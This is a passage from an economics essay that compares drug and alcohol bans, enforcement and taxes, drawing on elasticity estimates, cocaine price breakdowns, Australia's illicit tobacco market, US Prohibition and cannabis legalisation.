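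Becker and colleagues do not say why a government might value consumption at less than users pay for it. It might do so because consumption harms other people, or because it thinks an addict's willingness to pay is a poor guide to his welfare. The same threshold would apply to a ban on AI agents, although the agents could be far more valuable to users and do far more harm.

### How strongly drug users respond to prices

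Becker and colleagues used an elasticity of about −0.5, the central value in the estimates they had, but warned that none was reliable. More recent work suggests that demand responds more strongly to price. Payne, Manning and colleagues (2020), in *The price elasticity of demand for illicit drugs*, reviewed 35 studies. They took each study's median estimate for each drug, and the resulting 44 figures averaged about −0.9.

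| Drug | Number of estimates | Average elasticity | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin (including opium) | 19 | −0.94 | −2.11 to −0.22 |
| Cocaine | 9 | −0.84 | −2.44 to −0.10 |
| Cannabis | 11 | −0.79 | −1.90 to −0.05 |
| Amphetamines | 5 | −1.08 | −2.21 to +0.51 |

The positive figure for methamphetamine is more likely to reflect rising purity, which the study did not adjust its prices for, than a real tendency to buy more when the price rose.

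An earlier review, by Gallet in 2014, estimated −0.33. Payne and colleagues attribute the gap to his combining how much existing users cut down when the price rises with how many people stop using the drug or never start. The second response, called participation elasticity, is usually smaller, so including it moves the average closer to zero.

However, total consumption depends on both how many people consume and how much each consumes, so a government should add the two responses. For regular cannabis users, Payne and colleagues cite an elasticity of about −0.3 for the amount each person uses and −0.7 to −1.0 for participation. The sum is about −1.0 to −1.3, and enforcement stops increasing the resources used by the trade at −1. An average that covers only existing users could therefore understate the full response.

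Another weakness works in the opposite direction, because experiments that ask drug users what they would buy at hypothetical prices tend to find stronger responses than records of real purchases do. The ten estimates that Payne and colleagues class as experimental average −1.37, and the other 34 average −0.76. But one American study that tracked the daily purchases of 120 regular heroin users and also gave them an experiment got −0.8 with both methods.

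The choice of estimate changes the case for a ban considerably, even with costless enforcement:

| Elasticity | Basis | Harm needed per unit |
|---|---|---|
| −0.33 | Gallet's average | 3 times the price |
| −0.5 | Becker and colleagues' assumption | 2 times |
| −0.76 | Payne and colleagues' non-experimental estimates | 1.3 times |
| −0.9 | Payne and colleagues' overall average | 1.1 times |

The right row depends on the market. Payne and colleagues' average elasticity for heroin is −0.79 in the United States and −1.92 in Australia, though the Australian figure comes from two experiments. They also find that demand is more elastic in the long run, when people have had time to adjust. Long-run estimates are the relevant ones for a permanent ban.

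### What the government spends

Enforcement also costs the government money. Becker and colleagues write its bill as

*C*₁*E* + *C*₂*QE* + *C*₃*θQ*.

The first part of the enforcement cost, which might include an intelligence system, is the same whatever the size of the market. The second grows with the market, since policing twice as many sales with the same intensity takes twice as many officers. The third is the cost of punishing those who are caught.

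Elasticity also matters here, because a shrinking market costs less to police. In the example where enforcement intensity rises from 1 to 4, the price rises from $31 to $54. Suppose the market starts at 1,000 units and *C*₁, *C*₂ and *C*₃ are $1,000, $1 and $20.

| | Before | After, elasticity −0.5 | After, elasticity −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 1,000 | 758 | 435 |
| Fixed part | $1,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
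| Part that grows with the market | $1,000 | $3,030 | $1,740 |
| Punishment | $2,000 | $3,030 | $1,740 |
| Total | $4,000 | $10,060 | $7,480 |

If demand were elastic enough, tougher enforcement would shrink the market enough to reduce the total cost. With inelastic demand, tougher enforcement increases spending by both the government and suppliers. In an example from Becker and colleagues, the government pays $0.50 per unit to raise suppliers' costs by $1.50. Society then bears $2 of extra cost per unit, so enforcement is worthwhile only if the benefit of lower consumption outweighs that extra cost.

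Persuading people not to want the good avoids much of this problem, because a successful campaign reduces sales without raising suppliers' costs and leaves fewer sales to police. Becker and colleagues therefore find that when demand is inelastic, persuasion can be worthwhile even if enforcement is not, provided the campaign is cheap and effective and the good's social value is below its price.

### Which suppliers to pursue

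Real suppliers differ in their costs. Suppose a large smuggler can deliver a unit for $40, small smugglers need $100, and the large smuggler cannot supply the whole market. The price is $100, because buyers need the small smugglers as well. If police raise the large smuggler's cost to $60, he loses $20 of profit per unit and the price stays at $100. If they instead raise the small smugglers' cost to $120, the price rises to $120 and buyers buy less.

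Becker and colleagues conclude that a government trying to reduce consumption should concentrate on marginal suppliers, like the small smugglers here. Police rarely know suppliers' costs, but marginal suppliers tend to be smaller, newer and financially weaker. Light enforcement against big producers may therefore be efficient, although people often attribute it to bribery.

The large smuggler then earns an extra $20 on every unit. Becker and colleagues can treat this as a transfer from buyers to him, which costs society nothing overall. But if society places no value on a cartel's profits, pursuing small suppliers saves nothing. The extra profit may also cause harm by giving violent dealers more to fight over, as in Caulkins and colleagues' example of sheltered selling sites.

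Differences between suppliers also weaken the general case for enforcement. When supply is inelastic, suppliers absorb part of any added cost, so the price rises by less. Becker and colleagues' formula implies that enforcement is then worth its cost only if the harm per unit, divided by the price, exceeds 1/*e* for demand plus 1/*e* for supply. With a demand elasticity of 0.5 and a supply elasticity of 1, the threshold is three times the price instead of two.

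### A tax backed by enforcement

A tax can raise the price while using fewer resources than a ban. Becker and colleagues imagine a government that has chosen the best level of enforcement for a ban, which makes illegal supply cost *P*\*. It then legalises the good, keeps the same threat against anyone who sells it untaxed, and sets a tax slightly below *P*\* − *c*. Legal firms can undercut illegal ones, so illegal suppliers close or start paying the tax. Buyers pay almost the same price as under the ban. The treasury collects the difference between that price and the production cost, and the government pays only the fixed part of the enforcement cost because there are no illegal sales to police.

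The best tax may be much higher than the markup under the best ban. The table shows an example for a good that costs $100 to produce and does $300 of harm per unit, with a demand elasticity of −0.5 and 1,000 units sold in a free market. It leaves out the cost of policing.

| | Free market | Best ban | Best tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $100 | $150 | $400 |
| Units sold | 1,000 | 816 | 500 |
| Buyers' spending | $100,000 | $122,500 | $200,000 |
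| Resources used | $100,000 | $122,500 | $50,000 |
| Tax revenue | none | none | $150,000 |

The ban stops at $150 because every further increase wastes resources. The tax can equal the full $300 of harm because the money can be used elsewhere. So legalisation with a high tax leads to less consumption than the best ban, which is Becker and colleagues' most surprising result.

The result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that making the good illegal does not itself reduce demand much. If many people avoid a good because it is illegal, a ban has an advantage that the model leaves out. Becker and colleagues call the evidence on this unclear. The second assumption is that the government can make illegal supply cost more than the taxed price. In the example, illegal sellers' costs would have to exceed $400, but the best ban raises them only to $150. Becker and colleagues reply that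 a harsh enough threat can support any tax and seldom has to be carried out.

### Detection costs and unpaid fines

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, had already argued that a ban can be preferable to a tax because violations can be easier to find. If a town forbids liquor sales on Sundays, an inspector can spot a violation by driving past the shop, and any neighbour can report it. If the town taxes Sunday sales instead, the shopkeeper can record them as Saturday's, and someone has to examine the books.

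Suppose a conviction is worth $10 to an inspector, proving a violation costs him $6, and finding an unpaid tax costs another $5. He will spend $6 to enforce a ban but not $11 to enforce a tax. If a conviction were worth $12, he would enforce either, and Glaeser and Shleifer would prefer the tax because it lets the most valuable sales continue. Their case for bans applies when officials have enough incentive to prove violations but not enough to search for unpaid taxes as well.

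Becker and colleagues object that Glaeser and Shleifer's model treats a ban as self-enforcing once violations are easy to prove. In the model, an enforced ban closes the whole industry, as a ban on Sunday opening might do for shops that day. Drug dealers, however, stay in business and hide, so the police still have to search for them.

A fine moves money from the offender to the government, while a prison sentence takes years of a person's life and costs the government money. If illegal suppliers could pay a fixed fine on each unit, a ban would work much like a tax. But many have too little money to pay (lawyers call them "judgment proof"), so courts have to imprison them. Their inability to pay makes a ban more expensive, but it also makes a tax harder to enforce, because people who evade the tax may be just as hard to fine.

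### Illicit tobacco in Australia

Australia taxes cigarettes at about A$1.50 each, or A$30 for a pack of 20, and has lost control of much of the market. According to Tobacco Reporter's *Extent of Australia’s Illicit Tobacco Crisis Coming to Light*, legal packs cost nearly A$50 while smuggled ones sell for about A$15.

Estimates of the illegal share vary widely. The ITEC Commissioner, who coordinates Australia's response, estimated in the *Illicit Tobacco and E-cigarette Commissioner Report 2024-25* (2025) that about half of all tobacco sold was illicit. The Australian Bureau of Statistics measured traces of nicotine in wastewater and subtracted what legal tobacco could account for. Its *Household consumption of illicit tobacco and nicotine products* (2026) estimated that the illegal share of all nicotine, including vapes, rose from 12 percent in 2017 to 80 percent in 2025. For the period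 the commissioner covered, and using the same narrower definition, the bureau's estimate was 69 percent.

The price of legal tobacco in Australia almost tripled from late 2016. Prieger and Kulick report that most studies put the elasticity of demand for cigarettes between −0.3 and −0.5. At those elasticities, a tripling would cut consumption by 28 to 42 percent, and by less after allowing for general inflation. Legal consumption actually fell by more than two-thirds. Many smokers evidently switched to illegal tobacco, so demand for taxed cigarettes was far more elastic than demand for cigarettes overall. Tobacco revenue dropped from A$16.3 billion in 2019–20 to A$7.7 billion in 2024–25, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Australia Trying to Define Extent of Illicit Tobacco Crisis*.

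It is less clear whether Australians now smoke more. The wastewater figures imply that nicotine consumption per person rose by 22 percent between 2017 and 2025. But a government survey summarised in DB Recovery Resources' *Australia* (2026) found that the share of people who smoke daily fell from 8.3 percent in 2022–23 to 5.6 percent in 2025. Both could be true, since the wastewater figures include nicotine from vapes and cannot show whether more people are using nicotine or existing users are consuming more. Smokers may also be less willing to admit that they smoke, now that doing so often involves breaking the law.

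These events do not contradict Becker and colleagues' argument, because Australia did not meet its main condition. A tax of A$30 a pack can be sustained only if smuggling costs at least A$30 a pack more than legal production. A legal pack of 20 that sells for A$50 would cost about A$15 without the tobacco tax and the 10 percent sales tax, the same as a smuggled pack. Legal companies may have wide profit margins, so the smugglers' price could still include some risk premium. But the threat of punishment plainly did not raise smugglers' costs enough to sustain the tax.

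*The Illicit Tobacco Crisis in Australia*, a report by the opposition parties' Coalition Taskforce to Tackle Illegal Tobacco, notes that the border force seized 2.53 billion cigarettes in 2024–25 and cites the commissioner's estimate that the illegal market was worth A$4.1 billion to A$6.9 billion. At A$0.75 a cigarette, that would be 5.5 to 9.2 billion cigarettes, so very roughly one was seized for every two to four sold. These odds would alarm a smuggler whose goods were expensive to replace. But if a pack cost A$5 to bring in, replacing the seized ones would add only A$1.40 to A$2.30 to the cost of each pack sold.

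Punishment is the other way to raise smugglers' costs. The ITEC Commissioner says criminal groups entered the tobacco trade partly because its penalties are lower than those for other illicit goods, although they smuggle tobacco much as they smuggle drugs. In the formula, *θ* was substantial but *c* and *F* were small, so the price stayed low.

Harsher penalties might have deterred smugglers more cheaply before the illegal market grew. Becker and colleagues' tax is inexpensive to enforce because the threat of punishment prevents all illegal sales. When half the market or more is already illegal, the government also has to pay the enforcement costs that grow with the market, possibly for years before sellers return to legal trade.

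Australia's experience also suggests that a ban can be hard to enforce even when violations are easy to see. Only pharmacies may sell vapes, so any vape on a convenience-store shelf is illegal, yet the commissioner finds that most of the vape market operates outside the rules. Illegal cigarettes are often just as obvious. Legal packs must be plain and carry health warnings, but in a survey reported by SBS News, nearly one in four smokers had recently bought branded packs without the warnings. More than half of these buyers got them from a tobacconist. Inspectors could have found these sales by walking into the shops, so the difficulty seems to have been in closing the shops and punishing their owners. The Straits Times' *Australian state cracks down on illegal tobacco shops as nicotine use surges* (2026) reports that Victoria's government proposed a bill in June 2026 to let police and the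 tobacco licensing regulator issue closure notices.

The opposition wants to cut the tobacco tax. Economics for Health's *Cutting the Tobacco Excise Won't Stop the Illegal Trade* (2026) argues against this, and prices give its argument some support. If the government halved the tax and sellers passed on the whole saving, an A$50 pack would still cost about A$33, more than twice the price of a smuggled one. Some smokers would pay that much to buy legally. To win back those who buy on price alone, the government would have to remove nearly all of the tax or make smuggling much more expensive.

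## Prices and consumption with a ban and without one

Smuggled cigarettes in Australia cost about as much as legal ones would without the tobacco tax. Cocaine sells for far more than it costs to grow, refine and transport. Researchers need to know what a legal gram would cost to work out how much of that difference a ban causes, but cocaine has no ordinary legal market where they could look up the price, so they have added up dealers' costs and compared cocaine with legal goods such as coffee. For alcohol and cannabis, they can also study what happened when governments changed the law.

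### What made up the price of cocaine

Caulkins and Reuter give this breakdown of the American retail price in 1990:

| Component | Share of the retail price |
|---|---|
| Compensation for physical risk | 33% |
| Compensation for the risk of prison | 24% |
| Retail labour | 13% |
| Importing | 12% |
| Seizures of drugs and assets | 8–11% |
| Higher-level labour | about 3% |
| Money laundering | 2–4% |
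| Packaging, processing and stock | about 2% |
| Wholesale price in Colombia | 1% |

The two entries for risk make up 57 percent of the price. Nearly all of what smugglers charge for importing is also compensation for risk. Together with seizures and money laundering, these costs account for about four-fifths of the price, and a legal seller would have almost none of them. Most of the rest is labour, which illegality also makes more expensive.

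The retail labour entry comes from the study of dealers in Washington, DC. In 1988 the median daily cocaine seller there worked 66 hours a month and sold $3,600 worth. These dealers could earn about $7 an hour in legal jobs, so they gave up $462 a month in legal wages, or 13 percent of their sales. The calculation assumes that they could have found another 66 hours of legal work. Labour's share also depends on the city. A Chicago gang whose accounts Levitt and Venkatesh studied sold only about $1,000 a month per dealer and paid its street sellers about $470. If all of that pay compensated them for their time, labour would make up almost half of the retail price. Some of it presumably compensated them for danger, and the gang's younger members may have had worse legal options than the Washington dealers.

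Physical risk is the largest entry in the table and probably the least reliable. It also comes from Washington in the late 1980s, when the market was near its peak and had drawn in many violent young men. The estimate depends heavily on the value placed on a dealer's life, as a rough calculation shows. Sales of $3,600 a month come to $43,200 a year, and the earlier figures for Washington put compensation for injury and death at $12,600, or 29 percent of those sales. That assumes $7,500 for each percentage point of the risk of death. At $5,000 the share would be 21 percent, and at $10,000 it would be 37 percent. Because this entry can vary so much, the table's total of about 100 is weak evidence that the entries are right.

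### From the farm to the street

Prices along the supply chain are easier to observe than dealers' attitudes to risk. *The organization and measurement of the international drug trade* (Reuter, 1994) gives the 1992 price of a kilogram of cocaine at six stages, starting with the price of the coca leaf needed to make it.

| Stage | Price per kilogram | Added at this stage | Share of retail price |
|---|---|---|---|
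| Leaf, Peru | $650 | $650 | 0.3% |
| Export, Colombia | $1,050 | $400 | 0.2% |
| Import, Miami | $23,000 | $21,950 | 12% |
| Sold by the kilogram, Chicago | $33,000 | $10,000 | 5% |
| Sold by the ounce, Chicago | $52,000 | $19,000 | 10% |
| Retail, Chicago | $188,000 | $136,000 | 72% |

The price rose 22-fold between Colombia and Miami, by far the largest proportional increase. But the last step, from the ounce dealer to the user, added six times as much money to the price.

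Reuter attributes the markup at the last step to the risk of each small sale. On the Washington figures, selling a quarter of a gram gave a dealer a 1 in 3,000 chance of prison and a 1 in 70,000 chance of being killed. He thought a markup of $10 a sale for these risks was not unreasonable, or $40 a gram. At the dollar values in the earlier Washington calculation, the same risks are worth about $24 a sale, or $97 a gram. The street markup was $136 a gram, so risk could account for less than a third of it or more than two-thirds, depending on how much dealers wanted to be paid for taking the risk.

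Smuggling heroin cost more per kilogram than the risks alone would suggest, because much of it travelled in small loads. A courier could carry about three-quarters of a kilogram inside the body. Reuter guessed that someone from a poor country might accept $5,000 for a one in ten chance of prison. Adding $3,000 for travel would bring the cost of smuggling to about $11,000 a kilogram, which was still only 2 percent of a retail price of $500,000.

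Cocaine prices still rose steeply on the way to the United States a quarter of a century later. A kilogram cost $1,654 wholesale in Colombia in 2018 and $12,500 in Mexico in 2017, according to United Nations figures in Drug Policy Facts' *UNODC Estimates of the Wholesale Price of Cocaine*. The American range for 2018 was $4,000 to $45,000, which is too wide to give a reliable markup for the final border crossing.

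### What legal cocaine would cost

A large markup does not prove that a ban caused it. Miron (2003), in *The Effect of Drug Prohibition on Drug Prices*, points out that every product has to be stored, moved and sold, and that some legal goods also cost hundreds of times as much as their raw materials. He divided the retail price of several goods by the price of the crop they are made from. (For tea he used the auction price.) The ratio was 262 for cocaine and 844 for heroin. For legal goods it depended heavily on where people bought them:

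| Good | Bought in a shop | Served in a café or bar |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 3–3.5 (ground) | 126–148 (espresso) |
| Tea | 8 (ordinary tea bags) | 233 |
| Chocolate | 88 (milk chocolate) | 441 (hot chocolate) |
| Beer | 139–185 | 556 |

If legal cocaine resembled ground coffee, the black-market price would be about 80 times the legal one. If it resembled espresso, the black-market price would be only twice the legal one; for heroin, the same comparison gives six times. Miron thinks the true ratios lie between these cases but finds the espresso comparison plausible, because users buy drugs in small, ready-to-use amounts.

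He also objects to comparing a ban with a market free of taxes and rules. Legal firms pay taxes, which came to 26 percent of American national income in 1995. He estimates that environmental, health and safety rules add about 10 percent to retail prices, and that advertising takes another 7 to 15 percent of revenue in comparable industries. Minimum wages, permits and insurance add a little more. Altogether, he reckons that these costs roughly double legal prices. Drug dealers avoid most of them, so a ban removes much of this expense while adding the cost of risk.

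Miron's second method uses the prices of legal drugs. American doctors use cocaine as a local anaesthetic, and laboratories buy small amounts for testing. In 100-gram lots, legal cocaine sold for about $49 a gram, compared with about $34 on the black market. But only one American company made bulk cocaine legally. The Drug Enforcement Administration had found that foreign prices were 13 to 22 percent of the American price, so Miron divided the legal price by 5.7 to remove the monopoly markup. The result is less than $9 a gram, about a quarter of the black-market price. A similar calculation for heroin puts the black-market price at 19 times the legal one, but it depends on two large adjustments, for the monopoly markup and for the extra cost of research-grade material.

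Combining the two methods, Miron concludes that cocaine cost 2 to 4 times as much as it would in a legal market, and heroin 6 to 19 times as much. Earlier writers had suggested 10 to 40 times for cocaine and hundreds of times for heroin.

Caulkins disputes this kind of comparison in his chapter of *Ending the Drug Wars*, a collection from LSE IDEAS, a foreign-policy centre. Distribution makes up a large share of the price of coffee or wheat because these goods are cheap for their weight. Silver is a better guide to the cost of distributing something valuable. A silver round (a coin-shaped piece of bullion) costs only 9 percent more at a coin shop than the metal does on the world market, a difference of 7 cents a gram. The price of a pure gram of cocaine rose from $2.68 at export to $175 on the street in the United States. Even if legal cocaine rose by 635 percent after export, as coffee sold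 by the cup in a convenience store does, and by silver's 7 cents as well, a gram would cost about $20, and the street price was almost nine times that.

Calculating the price per dose also suggests that the espresso comparison overstates what legal cocaine would cost. LSE IDEAS takes a dose of cocaine to be 0.2 grams. In Miron's data, the leaf for that dose cost about 9 cents, so the espresso ratio implies a legal price of almost $13 a dose. But his espresso cost about 25 cents per gram of coffee, or some $2 for a drink made with eight grams. A café's rent and wages wouldn't be six times higher just because the raw material was more expensive. If serving a dose of cocaine added $2, as it does for coffee, legal cocaine would cost about $10 a gram before refining costs and any special tax, roughly a twelfth of Miron's street price of $122.

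The estimate from legal medicines compares prices for 100-gram lots, but dealers add most of the markup later, when they divide the drug into grams. The estimate may therefore be reasonable for wholesale cocaine but too low for the prices users pay.

Miron's check on how much enforcement raises costs leaves out some of the same risk. He assumes that illegal work pays at most $10 an hour, about double the minimum wage, and finds that enforcement would double or triple costs. The Washington dealers made around $32 an hour before any allowance for danger. Miron excludes such figures as the earnings of people who put their own money into the business. But these sellers also faced prison and violence, and the price of cocaine had to compensate them for both. He acknowledges that his calculation omits bribes and the cost of working inefficiently.

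Prohibition therefore seems more likely to multiply the retail price of cocaine by about ten than by two, though the higher figure rests on guesses about a legal industry that doesn't exist. Taxes could close part of the gap between the legal and illegal prices. Miron believes that governments can double or triple the price of alcohol and cigarettes without creating a black market. On his lower estimates, a tax of that size could keep legal cocaine about as expensive as illegal cocaine is now. On Caulkins's figures, the tax would have to be about $155 a gram. Australia taxes cigarettes at only A$1.50 each and has still lost much of its tobacco market to smugglers.

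### Alcohol Prohibition in the United States

From January 1920 to December 1933, the American constitution banned making, selling or transporting alcoholic drinks. Nobody recorded how much people drank while the trade was illegal, so economists have to estimate it from the effects of drinking. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel (1991) used deaths from alcoholism, deaths from cirrhosis (liver scarring often caused by heavy drinking), arrests for drunkenness, and admissions to mental hospitals for alcoholic psychosis. They estimated how closely each measure followed drinking in years when sales were legal, then used that relationship to estimate how much people drank in the 1920s.

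By their estimates, drinking fell at first to about 30 percent of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60 or 70 percent over the next several years. Drinking was about the same just after repeal as in the last years of Prohibition, and it took about another decade to return to its old level.

These figures are only as reliable as the link between drinking and its consequences. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, tested that link for cirrhosis in 16 countries over roughly 40 years. Countries that drank more tended to have more cirrhosis deaths, with a correlation of 0.75, but within a country drinking and deaths often diverged from one year to the next. Deaths may also fall quickly when people stop drinking, because the liver partly recovers, while new damage can take years to kill.

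#### The fall before 1920

Cirrhosis killed an average of 7.3 Americans per 100,000 a year during Prohibition and 11.5 in the other years between 1900 and 1997. After allowing for other influences, Dills and Miron estimate that constitutional Prohibition reduced cirrhosis deaths by 10 to 20 percent. Several writers credited it with cutting the death rate by almost half because they compared a year such as 1915 with one such as 1925. But the rate had started to decline in 1908, fell faster from about 1916 and had almost reached its low point by 1919, before the national ban began. It also did not jump after repeal. A slow build-up of liver damage could explain that, but across the 16 countries they studied, Dills and Miron found only mild evidence that cirrhosis deaths respond differently to increases in drinking than to decreases.

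Dills and Miron doubt that state bans explain much of the earlier decline, although 31 states had one by 1918. The dry states were mostly rural, and 52 percent of Americans still lived in wet ones. Many of the laws were also lax. Virginia let residents import a quart of spirits every 30 days, and Alabama allowed two quarts every 15 days.

Law and Marks (2020), in *Did Early Twentieth-Century Alcohol Prohibition Affect Mortality?*, reach a different conclusion about the laws introduced between 1900 and 1920. After correcting the dates on which enforcement began and counting dry counties inside wet states, they found that the bans significantly reduced deaths from alcohol-related disease and poor decisions. A study that treats a half-dry state as wet tends to miss this effect because it compares dry places with partly dry ones.

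The federal government also raised the tax on alcohol shortly before it closed the distilleries in 1917 and the breweries in 1918. Dills and Miron accept that these policies, along with other causes, may have contributed to the fall in cirrhosis. Their 10 to 20 percent is therefore an estimate of what the constitutional ban added to several years of restrictions. A comparison of a ban with an ordinary legal market should also count whatever part of the earlier decline the closures and state laws caused, but nobody has measured that part well.

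#### Arrests for drunkenness

Arrests are a useful measure of drinking because they follow it without a long delay. In *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, Dills, Jacobson and Miron used police figures that two lobby groups on opposite sides of the debate had collected from hundreds of American cities. Before 1920, both sets of figures followed national alcohol consumption closely, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.89. Arrests fell for eight years in a row to a minimum in 1920, then rose and levelled off from 1923 at 36 to 52 percent below their pre-1918 average.

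The authors then tried to separate the effect of Prohibition from the effects of changes in income, taxes, the age of the population and wartime restrictions. They found that Prohibition reduced arrests by about 20 to 30 percent in 1920–22 and had no clear effect in 1923–25. This is consistent with Miron and Zwiebel's finding that the ban worked best at the start. But very little of the later effect remains after these adjustments, even though actual arrests stayed well below their old level.

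The adjustment for age, income and taxes may be unreliable. In Dills and colleagues' estimates, a rise of one percentage point in the share of Americans aged 15 to 24 is associated with a rise of more than 40 percent in drunkenness arrests, which is hard to believe. The national figures give only one observation a year for at most 16 years, so it is hard to separate the effect of one national trend from that of another. Some of the effect attributed to the population's age may be due to the ban.

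The police may also have changed how they dealt with drunkenness. If they became stricter, arrest figures would make Prohibition look less effective than it was. If they ignored drunks to suggest that the law was working, or charged them under the new Prohibition laws instead, the figures would make it look more effective. Dills and colleagues say they cannot resolve this.

#### Prices under Prohibition

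Price evidence for the 1920s is thin. *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank opposed to such bans, cites price quotations that the economist Irving Fisher had used to argue that Prohibition was working. In those quotations, beer rose by more than 700 percent, brandy by 433 percent and spirits by 270 percent. Beer is harder to hide than spirits because it is bulkier for the same amount of alcohol. The Cato Institute argues that the change in relative prices pushed drinkers towards spirits, which suggests that a ban can alter what people consume as well as how much.

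Such price rises are hard to reconcile with a small fall in drinking. Spirits at 3.7 times their old price would cut consumption by about half if the elasticity of demand were −0.5. A fall of only 10 to 20 percent implies an elasticity of about −0.1 to −0.2, while Miron and Zwiebel's later figure of 60 to 70 percent of the old level implies −0.3 to −0.4. In *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, Miron (1999) found a modest and possibly even positive effect on drinking and offered three explanations. Demand might be inelastic, although many studies find otherwise. The ban might have made alcohol more attractive as a forbidden fruit. Or prices might not have risen much, because bootleggers could evade taxes and regulations cheaply. He saw some support in the existing data for the last explanation, which conflicts with Fisher's price quotations.

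The initial fall is the best-supported finding, since both the arrests and Miron and Zwiebel's combined estimates show it. The size of the lasting effect is much less certain. The evidence is compatible with a reduction of a third or a considerably smaller one.

### Cannabis

Cannabis offers a more recent comparison. In the western United States, a pound of high-potency cannabis sold wholesale for about $3,500 in 2008. Several states then gave their medical cannabis industries formal legal status, under rules so loose that almost anyone could get a doctor's recommendation. By 2013, growers typically received about $2,000 a pound, 43 percent less, according to Caulkins in the LSE IDEAS collection. Federal law still banned the drug, and federal agents occasionally acted against growers and shops.

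Production costs suggest that the price could fall much further. The supplier of Dutch medical cannabis, working on a small scale under strict quality controls, produced it for about $490 a pound. Caulkins expected an American industry with larger farms and no federal ban to produce it for less, and projected that wholesale prices before tax would fall more than 90 percent below those of 2008. A legal grower can use a greenhouse or an open field without worrying that police helicopters will spot the plants, and can spread the cost of equipment over a much larger crop.

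To keep the price where it had been, a government would need a tax of more than $3,100 a pound, or about $7 a gram. Caulkins notes that no government has sustained a tax this high relative to the product's weight, and he expects large-scale evasion unless officials design the whole market around collecting it.

These figures date from early 2014, when licensed recreational sales in Colorado and Washington State had just begun. They show that growers charged less once the law at least partly protected them, but they are too early to show how far retail prices later fell, how many more people used cannabis or how much of the trade stayed illegal.

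#### Predicting use from a very large price fall

Predictions of use are much less certain than predictions of price. Researchers have estimated elasticities from modest price changes under a ban, but legalisation would cause a far larger change, so its effect on use depends on the shape of the demand curve at prices nobody has observed. The table applies two common assumptions to Caulkins's illustrative figures. With a straight demand curve, each further dollar off the price adds the same amount to consumption. Constant elasticity means that each further 1% fall in price raises consumption by a fixed percentage.

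| | Fall in price | Elasticity at current prices | Rise in use, straight demand curve | Rise in use, constant elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannabis | 75% | −0.5 | 38% | 100% |
| Cocaine | 90% | −0.75 | 68% | 460% |

For cocaine, the two assumptions differ by a factor of almost seven, though both fit the same data from the illegal market. Caulkins assumed that legalisation would double cannabis use and triple the use of cocaine, heroin and methamphetamine, but called these numbers placeholders.

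Legalisation also affects drug use in ways unrelated to price. Shops and advertising make a drug easier to find, and some people who obey the law will try it once it is legal. Robert MacCoun, a psychologist who studies drug policy, estimated that such effects would have increased cannabis use in California by 5 to 50 percent if the state had legalised the drug in 2010. However, easy access alone does not lead most people to use a drug. Between 1985 and 1997, more than 40 percent of American high-school seniors said in surveys each year that they could easily get cocaine, but no more than about 13 percent had used it in the previous year.

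Caulkins observes that cannabis is the only illegal drug whose use approaches that of alcohol, nicotine or caffeine, and that governments arguably don't take its prohibition very seriously. This pattern is consistent with the view that serious bans keep use down, but also with people liking cannabis more than heroin.

### Why an average markup says little about extra enforcement

The evidence is strong enough to conclude that bans raise drug prices. Cocaine and heroin cost several times what they would in a legal market, even by the estimates of Miron, who set out to show that others had exaggerated. The fall in cannabis prices also supports this conclusion. Bans appear to reduce consumption too, most clearly in Prohibition's first years, but the long-run reduction could be large or small.

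Comparing the legal and illegal prices of a good doesn't show how much further enforcement would raise the price. Suppose a gram costs $175 under a ban and would cost $20 if it were legal. If every unit of enforcement has added the same amount to the price, doubling enforcement would add another $155. If the first tenth of the enforcement added the whole $155 because it was enough to drive sellers into hiding, doubling enforcement would add nothing. Both prices are the same in either case, so researchers could tell the two cases apart only by observing the price at other levels of enforcement.

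The breakdown of the 1990 cocaine price is easy to misread in the same way. Compensation for the risk of prison made up 24 percent of the price, but doubling that risk would raise the price by 24 percent only if every other cost stayed the same and dealers noticed the change and responded in full. Cocaine became cheaper over the following years even though imprisonment rose.

Studies of Prohibition have a similar limitation. They mostly record whether alcohol was legal in a given place and year, so a dry state with a handful of agents counts the same as one with hundreds. The western cannabis markets come closer to testing a change in the intensity of enforcement, since federal law stayed in place while growers' risks fell. But state law also changed, giving growers licences, customers and the chance to invest in larger premises, so the price fall of $1,500 a pound cannot be attributed to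 fewer arrests alone.

Comparing markups between countries does not solve the problem either. In Caulkins's figures, the price of cocaine rises 4.7-fold between the wholesaler and the street in the United States, while the price of heroin rises only 1.6-fold in Britain. He thinks tougher American enforcement explains the difference. Yet the price of cannabis resin rises 3.3-fold in the Netherlands, even though the country in practice lets shops sell it in small amounts. In dollars per gram, the markups are in the order he would expect, at $138 for cocaine, $32 for heroin and $6 for resin. But these drugs also differ in value, customers and the size of a typical sale, any of which could produce the same order even if policing were the same.

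## Statistical studies of tougher enforcement

Drug enforcement in the United States toughened sharply after 1980, which lets researchers observe one ban at very different levels of enforcement. *An empirical analysis of imprisoning drug offenders* (Kuziemko and Levitt, 2004) reports that American prisons held about 24,000 people for drug crimes in 1980 and nearly 400,000 twenty years later. On the figures from Caulkins and Reuter, the purity-adjusted price of cocaine fell by about three-quarters between 1985 and 2005, while a seller's risk of prison plausibly rose more than fivefold. That increase in risk should have made cocaine much more expensive.

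Prices might have fallen even further without enforcement, so the falling price doesn't prove that enforcement had no effect. But researchers first had to establish that each seller's risk had risen, and the usual figures measure that poorly.

### Measuring enforcement, prices and the size of the market

Caulkins and Reuter call it misleading to cite rising drug arrests as proof that American policy keeps getting tougher, as critics often do. Police make more than 1.5 million drug arrests a year, but about half are for possessing marijuana, and few of those lead to a jail sentence. Marijuana arrests nearly doubled in the 1990s, partly because cities such as New York began arresting people who smoked in plain view. Arrests for selling cocaine or heroin, meanwhile, had fallen by a third from their 1990 peak.

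Far more of the people arrested were going to prison, a much heavier penalty than arrest, so looking only at those sales arrests would also give the false impression that enforcement had eased. Kuziemko and Levitt report that drug arrests roughly tripled after 1980, while the number of drug offenders entering state prisons each year rose more than tenfold in under a decade.

The risk of imprisonment also differs greatly between drugs. Street sellers of cocaine and heroin in Washington, DC, spent about a fifth of their time in jail or prison. For marijuana, Caulkins and Reuter compare 1.1 million sellers with 27,000 state prisoners, or about 40 years of selling for each year in prison.

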